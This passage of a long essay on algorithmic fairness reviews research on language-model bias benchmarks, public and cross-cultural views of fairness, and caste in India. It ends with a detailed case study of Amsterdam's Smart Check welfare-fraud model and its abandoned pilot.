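| Question set | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
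| Harmful assumptions | 17% → 0% | 38% → 39% | 42% → 7% |
| Offensive remarks | 27% → 9% | 13% → 51% | 50% → 26% |
| Affirmative action | 77% → 5% | 12% → 5% | 29% → 20% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% → 2% | 56% → 28% | 63% → 24% |

Ten of the twelve scores fell. After the request, GPT-5.6 Luna treated the groups alike on almost every affirmative-action question, including all those where the benchmark counts doing so as correct. Part of the fall may come from asking the question twice. Zhang and colleagues included a control that repeated the question without new instructions, but two of their tables give incompatible figures for it.

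Zhang and colleagues think the models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is an easier rule. So they asked each model to decide whether group membership mattered before answering. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's difference awareness on affirmative action from 77% to 90%, but the model had mostly replaced one blanket rule with another. It now said that group membership mattered in 97% of cases, when it should have been half, and its success on questions that called for equal treatment fell from 44% to 14%.

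Results also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) found that Gemma 2 9B's difference awareness on the affirmative-action set ranged from 0.02 to 0.83 across 22 prompt combinations. A single score is therefore a weak predictor of how a model will behave in use.

Training may work better than prompting, but can introduce other problems. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained an older model, Llama 3 8B, to judge whether a question called for a distinction. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 69%, almost entirely because it stopped drawing distinctions where none was called for. An early round of training also made some explanations worse. Asked whether a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholics for a post in religious education, the model correctly answered yes, but added that Catholics had a superior understanding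 of morality. Further training on safer explanations removed most such cases.

Researchers at Meta adapted counterfactual fairness to open-ended answers by comparing a model's answers to two prompts that differed only in the race or sex they mentioned (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*). They found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a second model rates highly, improved answers overall but widened the gap in quality between groups. One cause was the rating model, which scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

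Demir and colleagues reward the model for giving equally good answers to both prompts. To keep the rating model's bias out of the comparison, they swap the words for race or sex in one answer and rate both answers under the same prompt. The method narrowed the gap without lowering overall quality, and the model still adapted its answers when race or sex was relevant. Changing a word in a prompt is much easier than changing a person's sex in a causal model, but someone still has to decide when the word should change the answer. The team did this by labelling about 2,500 pairs of prompts under a policy they had developed with experts.

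## Whose judgement of fairness counts: public opinion and culture

Demir and colleagues relied on experts to help decide when a person's race or sex should change a model's answer. Others would leave such choices to the people a system affects, or base them on the traditions of the society that uses it. Who decides would matter less if everyone favoured the same reading of fairness, so researchers have asked members of the public which reading they favour.

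### Two experiments with different winners

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, recruited 100 online workers to judge predictions of crime and another 100 to judge predictions of skin cancer. Each participant saw up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms and chose the more discriminatory one in each pair. The two algorithms were equally accurate overall. A picture showed ten people with their race and sex, each algorithm's predictions for them and the actual outcomes. Software selected each new pair to work out which of four kinds of equality the participant cared about: equal rates of positive predictions (demographic parity), equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, or an equal share of wrong predictions among the positive ones.

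Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of participants in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. None of the other three fairness definitions matched the choices of more than 4%. One typical participant objected that an algorithm "expected only black females to reoffend", without mentioning whether they had actually reoffended.

Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2018) got a different result when they asked about loans in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* In their scenario, two people each wanted $50,000 to start a business, but the loan officer had only $50,000 to lend. The participants, 200 Americans in one experiment and 1,800 in another, saw the applicants' repayment rates and rated three decisions: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to the rates (about $31,800 and $18,200 for rates of 70%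 and 40%). The proportional split generally got the highest ratings. When the rates were 55% and 50%, people preferred an equal split to giving everything to one applicant.

The second experiment also included the applicants' race. When one applicant was far more likely to repay, participants thought it fairer to give him all the money than to split it equally, but only if he was Black. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as some support for affirmative action.

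The two results would lead the lender to divide its money differently. Suppose the lender has £8 million, enough for its 800 loans of £10,000, and now lends a quarter of it to group B. Demographic parity would raise that share to half. Dividing the money in proportion to each applicant's chance of repaying would give about £7,270 to everyone in the high band and £1,820 to everyone in the low band, with 36% of the total going to group B.

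### Why the answers differ

The two studies framed the question differently. Srivastava and colleagues asked which algorithm was "discriminatory" and coloured each person by race and sex, which encouraged participants to compare groups. Saxena and colleagues asked what was "fair" between two individuals who differed mainly in repayment. The decisions also differed, because money can be divided between people but a court must either release a defendant or not.

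Counting positive predictions in a picture is also easier than working out error rates. To test whether this affected people's choices, Srivastava and colleagues showed the calculated gaps to another 20 people in each scenario. Demographic parity still matched the judgements of 17 of the 20 people who judged crime predictions, but only 9 of the 20 who judged cancer predictions. These samples are small, but some of the original preference may have come from the difficulty of the task.

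Higher stakes made people care more about accuracy. In a separate survey, participants chose between algorithms for medical predictions. One was right for 99% of men and 89% of women, another for 86% of both, and a third fell in between. More people chose the most accurate algorithm when a mistake could kill a patient than when the prediction concerned flu. The equal algorithm was less accurate than the first for both women and men, so choosing it would have been levelling down.

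*Fairness perceptions of algorithmic decision-making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 58 studies and found that researchers define and measure perceived fairness in many ways. An earlier version of the review (2021), with the same title, describes a bail study in which people preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. In another study, most people opposed using race or sex to predict crime, but support rose substantially once they heard that this could lead to better outcomes for minorities. Two studies found that people tend to think an algorithm fairer when it decides in their favour.

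Beliefs about the cause of a gap matter too. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people, most with some technical training, to rate imaginary cancer-detection systems. In one question, a model trained only on patients of Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on patients of Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three systems trained on both races. One was 88% accurate for everyone, one was 83% accurate for everyone, and one was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

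When participants saw a gap like this, they gave the highest average rating to the system that kept it. When they saw no gap, or had no information, they preferred equal accuracy. They preferred keeping the gap most clearly when the group with better results had less training data, which suggests its cases were easier to diagnose. It is odd to rate a system that is 88% accurate for everyone as less fair, since it harms nobody and helps Race B. Tong and colleagues think participants treated the original figures as a reference point. If so, a company could influence judgements of fairness by choosing which figures to show first.

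### Inequality that people accept

The psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom offered a general explanation for such preferences in *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* (2017). They reviewed two kinds of research that seem to conflict. In laboratory experiments, people usually divide goods equally, and children may throw away a spare eraser rather than give one person more than another. But adults asked to describe an ideal society choose one with considerable inequality. In one American survey, the richest fifth of the ideal society owned about three times as much as the poorest fifth.

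Starmans and colleagues argue that people object to unfairness, not to inequality itself. In the laboratory experiments, usually no participant has a better claim than another, so equal shares are also fair. When children hear that one of two recipients worked harder, they give that recipient more. On this account, survey respondents who tolerate the lender's 60% and 20% approval rates may simply think that group A earned its advantage.

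Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, tested how far Americans agree about the fairness of such algorithms. They assigned 1,193 people to read about an algorithm used in hiring or bail decisions. The algorithm either treated similar people alike whatever their group, favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination, or favoured groups that had historically been advantaged.

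Lima and colleagues found that participants of all political views and races approved of equal treatment and disapproved of favouring the privileged, but disagreed about favouring the marginalised. For hiring, the more liberal participants were, the more they trusted and supported an algorithm that favoured the marginalised. For bail, views differed by race instead, and white participants were less favourable than others. The descriptions never named the groups, so each participant had to imagine them. When asked who was marginalised, liberals were more likely to mention racial minorities, women, and gay and transgender people.

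### What affected people ask for

In these experiments, people could choose only among answers that researchers had written. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked 26 people without AI training to assess a credit-rating model. The participants chose which features to protect, how to measure fairness for each, and how large a gap to allow. They generally set stricter limits than experts use and wanted to protect many features that the law does not cover.

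In a follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) helped 18 people turn their own ideas about fairness into tests that a computer could run. One participant's test measured how many good borrowers the model correctly identified among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. Another set of rules gave sex no weight and foreign-worker status less weight than credit history. People can therefore state precise demands, though each session took about 95 minutes and a researcher was there to help.

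In *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) compared lay people with experts. They interviewed 29 experts (mostly sociologists and computer scientists), collected 171 complete survey responses and held six workshops. They recruited the lay participants through organisations that work with groups at risk of discrimination, including migrants and women facing social exclusion.

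Sociologists and computer scientists agreed that fairness depends on context and that the people affected should have a say. They differed over how much of fairness a formula can express. Some sociologists thought that even an unbiased system is unfair if its purpose is unfair, and gave facial recognition as an example. Computer scientists worried about robustness (whether a system still works in unexpected conditions), a concern lay people did not raise. Lay people wanted flexibility, which neither group of experts mentioned. An interviewee who had run workshops on lending described a similar conflict, in which lenders wanted AI to be systematic and their clients wanted it to be compassionate.

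Gibin and colleagues also asked 48 people to rank what a financial system should equalise between groups. They preferred equal true positive rates and ranked demographic parity lower. On that view, the lender's worst failing is that people who would repay are less likely to get a loan if they belong to group B. This contradicts Srivastava and colleagues' finding, but the question was again different, because participants compared verbal descriptions of the options instead of pictures of predictions.

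People also have concerns that asking them to choose between metrics would not reveal. *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus* analyses 3,697 written explanations of why an automated decision seemed fair or unfair. People wrote about the data and the technology, but also about its effects on society and the role of humans in the decision. In research by Gibin and colleagues, one participant gave "I am an educated white young male" as his reason for being comfortable with AI decisions.

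### Whether "fair" travels

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Western democracies. Of the 39 studies in the earlier version of Starke and colleagues' review, 23 took place in the United States and only one each in China and South Korea.

An experiment with children suggests that judgements of fairness vary with culture. In *Fair Is Not Fair Everywhere* (2015), Marie Schäfer, Daniel Haun and Michael Tomasello had pairs of children work together to obtain rewards and then divide them. Sometimes one child had produced more than the other. German children divided the rewards almost exactly in proportion to what each had produced. Samburu children in Kenya, from a herding society in which elders hold authority, did not take into account how much each had produced. Hai||om children in Namibia, from a partly hunter-gatherer society with little hierarchy, shared more equally than the other two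 groups and gave merit only a small role.

The proportional rule that Saxena's American participants preferred may therefore be a local norm. But one game with small rewards can't show what Samburu adults would consider fair in lending. The children may also have been applying a rule for sharing treats, and even in Germany that rule differs from the one for wages.

In *English: Meaning and Culture* (2006), the linguist Anna Wierzbicka argued that "fair" is a distinctively English concept with no exact equivalent in other European languages, let alone more distant ones. German speakers borrowed the English word. The word suggests people pursuing their own aims under rules that everyone can accept, as players do in a game.

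European law partly supports her view. The English text of the GDPR requires organisations to process data "fairly", while the French text uses *loyale* (loyal or honest) and the German uses *nach Treu und Glauben* (in good faith). Neither term suggests equal error rates. Still, a language can express an idea without having one word for it. French and German speakers argue about unjust pay and biased judges, and the Court of Justice applies the same law to all of them.

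### India and caste

In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues asked whether the usual fairness methods work in India. They interviewed 36 researchers, activists and other experts who worked with marginalised communities, and studied how Indian organisations used AI. They concluded that several assumptions of Western fairness work do not hold there. Data often leave out or misdescribe the poorest people. Developers are socially distant from the people their systems affect and may apply lower standards of protection to them. Officials and the public often admire AI too much to question it.

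Suppose the lender operates in an Indian city, where group A belongs to dominant castes and group B is Dalit, the people whom caste society once called untouchable. The lender scores applicants by their phone records.

| What the usual method assumes | What may happen in India |
|---|---|
| One phone belongs to one person | A woman shares her husband's phone, and his late payments lower her score |
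| The data cover the people who need loans | People without internet access never appear in the records |
| An auditor can find or estimate each person's group | Surnames often suggest caste, but their meaning varies by region and some families have changed theirs |
| Refused applicants can complain | They may not know that software was involved, or may fear the officials who hear complaints |

Adjusting the cut-off for each caste would leave most of these problems in place. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that changing a model to suit India can be "window dressing" when the people it affects have no power over it. They want communities to help decide what data mean and whether to use a system.

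Indian law also has its own conception of fairness. The constitution allows quotas, known as reservations, to counter caste disadvantage. The central government reserves 15% of its posts for Scheduled Castes, the legal category that includes most Dalits, and public universities commonly admit members of these castes with lower marks. Different cut-offs by caste are an ordinary way for these institutions to fill reserved places, whereas Title VII forbids American employers to use different cut-offs by race. India's central bank also requires commercial banks to direct 12% of their credit to "weaker sections", which include Scheduled Castes. An American fairness tool that treated every group-specific threshold as a fault would flag policies that Indian law permits or requires.

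Language models can also carry caste stereotypes that Western tests miss. For *Casteist but Not Racist?* (2023), Khyati Khandelwal and colleagues built a set of sentences about Indian groups and used it to test several models. Most of these models were more likely to produce stereotypes about caste and religion than about the categories Western researchers usually study, such as race.

In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* asked GPT-5 to complete 105 sentences about, for example, a learned man or a sewage cleaner with either "Brahmin" (a member of the priestly caste) or "Dalit". It chose the stereotype in 76% of them. The older GPT-4o had refused to answer 42% of the time. The result shows that a company could pass the usual tests for race and sex without having checked for caste prejudice, the kind that matters most to many Indian users. However, GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and a forced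 choice between two words doesn't show how a model would treat a Dalit loan applicant.

### Ubuntu-based and decolonial accounts

Tiribelli (2023), in *Inequalities and artificial intelligence*, argues that AI ethics relies on a narrow, mostly Western idea of the person as someone who reasons and chooses independently. In her view, that idea ignores how oppression limits people's options and can even shape what they want. She proposes drawing on relational theories, including feminist ethics and the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu.

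A common statement of Ubuntu is that a person is a person through other persons. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) uses it to argue that people become fully human through their relationships, so a system that treats them as separate bundles of data misunderstands them. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz derives from the same tradition the moral principle that people should honour relationships in which they share a way of life and care for each other's quality of life. By this standard, a savings club that covers for a member who falls ill does better than a lender that scores strangers accurately.

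This ethic of harmony resembles relational equality, but it holds that relationships make people who they are and need not be equal. Elders, for example, may have special authority. Such an ethic could put pressure on people who dissent. Metz's principle partly answers this worry, because people who silence someone don't show much care for her quality of life.

Decolonial accounts examine how AI continues the power relations of colonial rule. In *Decolonial AI* (2020), Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac give the example of companies testing systems in countries with weak legal protection. They want developers to learn from the people who are harmed. Tiribelli argues that parity models correct a system's outputs but leave the underlying inequality in place, and so help to legitimise it. She would use AI to find patterns that reveal where the inequality comes from. The lender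 could check whether low scores in group B cluster in districts where colonial authorities once seized land.

That would be useful to a government that can return land or pay compensation, but the lender would still have applicants waiting for an answer. Calling the opposing view simply "Western" is also misleading, since Tiribelli's allies include Western feminists and communitarians. Part of the dispute is between individualist and relational theories, and both have supporters in Europe and Africa.

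### From variation to relativism

People once disagreed about the shape of the earth, and some of them were wrong. This variation in views about fairness likewise doesn't show that fairness is whatever a society believes it to be.

Different practices can also express the same principle. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks, who burned their dead, what it would take to make them eat the bodies. He then asked the Callatiae, who ate their dead, what it would take to make them burn them instead. Both groups were horrified. Both thought they should honour their dead parents, but they disagreed about how.

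Some disputes over AI may be of this kind. The conservatives and liberals in Lima and colleagues' experiments could all believe in helping people who have suffered injustice, but disagree about who those people are. Likewise, if Samburu families pool their food, giving the more productive child a larger share might make no lasting difference to anyone. But disagreements about facts may not explain everything. Lima and colleagues gave some participants two paragraphs saying that hiring or bail had long been unjust, and this did not change their opinions of the algorithms. Either the text was too short to change anyone's beliefs about history, or the participants also disagreed about principle.

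Relativism also has trouble explaining how reformers can be right when most people disagree with them. B. R. Ambedkar, a Dalit lawyer who led the drafting of India's constitution, spent much of his life attacking caste. If fairness were whatever most of his society accepted, he would have been wrong by definition until he persuaded enough people. So would Americans who defended interracial marriage in 1958, when Gallup found that only 4% of the public approved of it. Decolonial writers are not relativists in this sense, because they say colonial rule was unjust whatever the colonisers believed.

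*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) makes a similar objection to research on public perceptions. Researchers who use people's reactions to choose a metric present their work as descriptive, but they assume that people are good judges of what is fair. That assumption is risky. If the lender's applicants voted, the 1,200 people it refuses could outvote the 800 it approves and divide the money equally, leaving everyone with too little to buy a van.

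Experts have no special authority over values either, though they can tell people which demands conflict. Affected people often know things that experts don't, such as who uses a shared phone. Public opinion also affects whether a system works, since people are more willing to obey decisions when they think the procedure was fair. The lender could therefore ask members of group B what its records leave out, and let them challenge its rules, without treating the majority view in either group as proof of who deserves a loan.

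## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model judged by each reading

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software to help decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The city consulted welfare recipients about the software, and tested it on real applicants after the recipients' representatives had asked the city to stop. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model through a public records request and published its findings in 2025 with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, and city officials ran them on the data and sent back the totals.

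### What the city wanted and what it built

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews every welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, but applicants may wait longer for their money. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

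According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much must repay the excess. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from *MIT Technology Review*, reports the city's forecast that Smart Check would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

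The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each feature affects a score. The model used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee there checked whether the case deserved investigation and another investigated it. A third employee, from the benefits department, made the final decision.

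The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of the cases in its training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

Officials defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of each group, because they wanted to spread the harm of needless investigations evenly. They also considered equalising the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are mistaken, but thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

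### The first test and the repair

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

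Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show how much depends on the measure.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were mistaken (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

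On the first three measures non-Dutch applicants fared worse, but a flag was more likely to be mistaken if the applicant was Dutch.

The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data deserved investigation. Weighting each of the 40 by 1.25 and each of the 60 by 0.83 makes both totals 50. Weighting the remaining Western applicants by 0.83 and the remaining non-Western applicants by 1.25 keeps each group's total at 100. The model then learns from data in which both groups are equally likely to deserve investigation. In effect, the city adopted the assumption that Friedler and colleagues call "we're all equal".

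The gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had reason to be cautious. CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* describes a study that the researcher Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020. She found that formulas meant to make algorithms fairer "don't always deliver on their promises", and that the quality of the original data matters most.

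### Objections and the live pilot

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member body of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, opposed it. The city responded to the council's objections by using fewer variables and dropping age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It added that using an algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

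The pilot went ahead in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time, flagged applicants faced real investigations. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at identifying cases that deserved attention. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a disparity the city had not checked for.

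Sources disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model. The Pulitzer Center's text says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' methodology says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely. If the methodology is right, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results on other applications.

Staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model, though their manager, Paul de Koning, admitted they could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

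### Error rates

Someone who judges fairness by equal statistics would object most to the original model's false positive rates of 44% and 26%. The city's repair aimed instead to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged. Dividing the second row of the table by the third shows that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the repaired model wrongly flagged exactly 15% of each group, it would meet the city's standard, yet among people with nothing to investigate it would flag 28% of the Dutch and 37% of the non-Dutch.

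Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates, and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. It could not avoid such trade-offs because it gives a model no new information about anyone.

The reversal in the pilot, where the model appeared biased against Dutch applicants, could partly reflect bias among city staff against non-Dutch applicants. A flag counts as wrong when staff find nothing that deserves investigation. If they search harder for errors among non-Dutch applicants, they will find more, and fewer flags against that group will seem mistaken. There is no direct evidence of such staff bias in Amsterdam, but *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that an internal analysis at UWV, a separate benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often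 and more harshly. Amsterdam could have tested for this bias by asking investigators to re-examine a sample of files with the names removed.

The pilot had only 1,600 applicants, so chance might explain the gap in wrong flags between men and women, depending on how many people the model wrongly flagged. Suppose half the applicants were women. If the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 240 men and 293 women, the ratio would be about the same, but chance would be an unlikely explanation.

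### Procedure

Judged as a procedure, Smart Check had strengths. It applied the same 15 features and the same cut-off to everyone, while two caseworkers may disagree about the same file. In a letter to its auditors, the city executive argued more generally that algorithms can give decisions a more uniform basis (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

The main procedural fault was a badly set cut-off. The model was trained on data in which most people deserved investigation, so it overestimated how many applicants did. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off would have fixed this. Reweighting did not fix it because it changed the balance between groups but not the cut-off.

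More fundamentally, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that officials had the right to use data about past behaviour to judge what citizens will do. He thinks nobody can predict that. His objection is weaker against a system that looks for errors in an application someone has already submitted, but it still has some force because the model inferred those errors from what investigators had found about other people.

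Whether applicants could respond to being flagged matters as much as consistency. Leiden University's *Roadmap Informatierechten bij profilering* (2025) confirms that the GDPR applies when authorities use personal data and algorithms to decide which welfare applications to investigate. An explanation that only staff can read doesn't help an applicant whose file lists an old address. Judging the procedure fully would require knowing what the city told flagged applicants and how often the first employee overruled the model.

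### Who bears the burden

A model can divide wrongful investigations equally between groups and still cause too many of them. By the city's figures, caseworkers flag about 70 people in every 1,000, and more than 35 of those investigations find nothing. A model that flagged 140 in every 1,000 with the same success rate would put more than 70 people through a needless investigation, even if it divided them equally between groups. Until 2007 the city visited every applicant's home, which gave all groups the same rate of investigation by levelling down.

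For someone who gives priority to the worst off, the pilot's main fault was the rise in investigations. The people investigated had applied for welfare because they had too little to live on, and a delayed payment could leave them unable to pay rent. Reweighting changed which applicants bore this burden. The strongest distributive argument for the project was that catching errors early keeps people out of debt, but that argument would need evidence of how many debts the pilot prevented and how long flagged applicants waited for their money.

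The city estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents personally. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such an algorithm would use the same kind of prediction to distribute a benefit instead of a burden.

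### Standing

On the relational reading, the city's treatment of the Participation Council may be a greater fault than any error rate. The city asked for the council's advice and accepted some of it, but overrode the council on whether the system should exist. IJmker and her fellow city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month set for its launch, and she felt they were "being informed" and had no real say.

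The City of Amsterdam's later *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* describes the Participation Council's input as "valuable" and adds that the algorithm "was eventually discontinued". It favours the city by leaving out that the council had asked for this more than a year earlier. An elected government need not give an advisory body a veto, but Forst's right to justification would at least require the city to answer the council's argument about the 3%. De Koning thought there was "too much emotion" in the group for it ever to agree, which explains the disagreement but does not answer that argument.

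Technical repairs could do little about the suspicion that applicants already faced. In 1984 a welfare employee secretly watched his neighbour, Albine Grumböck, a single mother, and she lost her benefits because a male friend visited her. She won in court, but investigators kept broad powers. In a letter (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2020), the executive answered the city council's request to explain how it prevented bias in handling welfare applications and dealt with discrimination complaints. Concern about human officials therefore predates the pilot. Interviews with people investigators visited because of Smart Check would show whether the model made the treatment of applicants better or worse.

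### European law

The model did not use nationality or ethnicity as a feature, so applicants challenging the original version would probably have claimed indirect discrimination. The EU's racial equality directive covers welfare benefits but excludes differences in treatment based on nationality, so applicants would have had to show a disadvantage to an ethnic group. Women wrongly flagged in the pilot would probably have had to rely on Dutch and human-rights law, because the Court of Justice has held that the directive on sex equality in social security does not cover general income support.

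No court ruled on the model or its repair. Preventing overpayments is a legitimate aim, but the model served it no better than the caseworkers did, which makes even a modest disadvantage hard to justify legally. The repair reduced the disparity in the early tests but did not solve this legal problem. It also used nationality to set the training weights, so a Dutch applicant whom only the repaired model flagged might have had a complaint too.

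Privacy law might have been a more direct route. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) analyses a 2020 ruling on SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. A court in The Hague held that the legislation behind SyRI did not strike a fair balance between detecting fraud and respecting privacy. Smart Check used less data and a more transparent model, so the ruling does not settle whether Smart Check was legal. But the Participation Council's point about proportionality is similar to the one that decided the SyRI case, and no parity metric includes it.

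### The city's defence and what followed

The city can say that it looked for bias before launch, let outsiders inspect the system and stopped when the results were poor. After the investigation appeared, a spokesperson added that Amsterdam had long favoured trust over punishing people for mistakes, but that national welfare law "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". This defence is fair up to a point, but the city's register entry still lists better judgement than staff among the model's advantages. The city last changed the entry in September 2025 and marks it as "out of use".

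Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, complained that stopping the pilot returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human officials. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and added that the council had always said so. She saw this as a reason to reform the process and saw no need to automate it.

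Opinion in the Netherlands has since moved further against such systems. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) reports that a state commission on discrimination and racism called on the government in May to halt data-driven fraud profiling. In June, Amnesty International's *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) demanded a ban covering social security, policing and migration. *Amnesty International* (Van Trigt, 2026), an article in a Dutch magazine for public officials, notes that there is little evidence that these algorithms work. Hilde Weerts is less certain about a ban. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she calls it a difficult question and suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

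Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by the time the investigation appeared.
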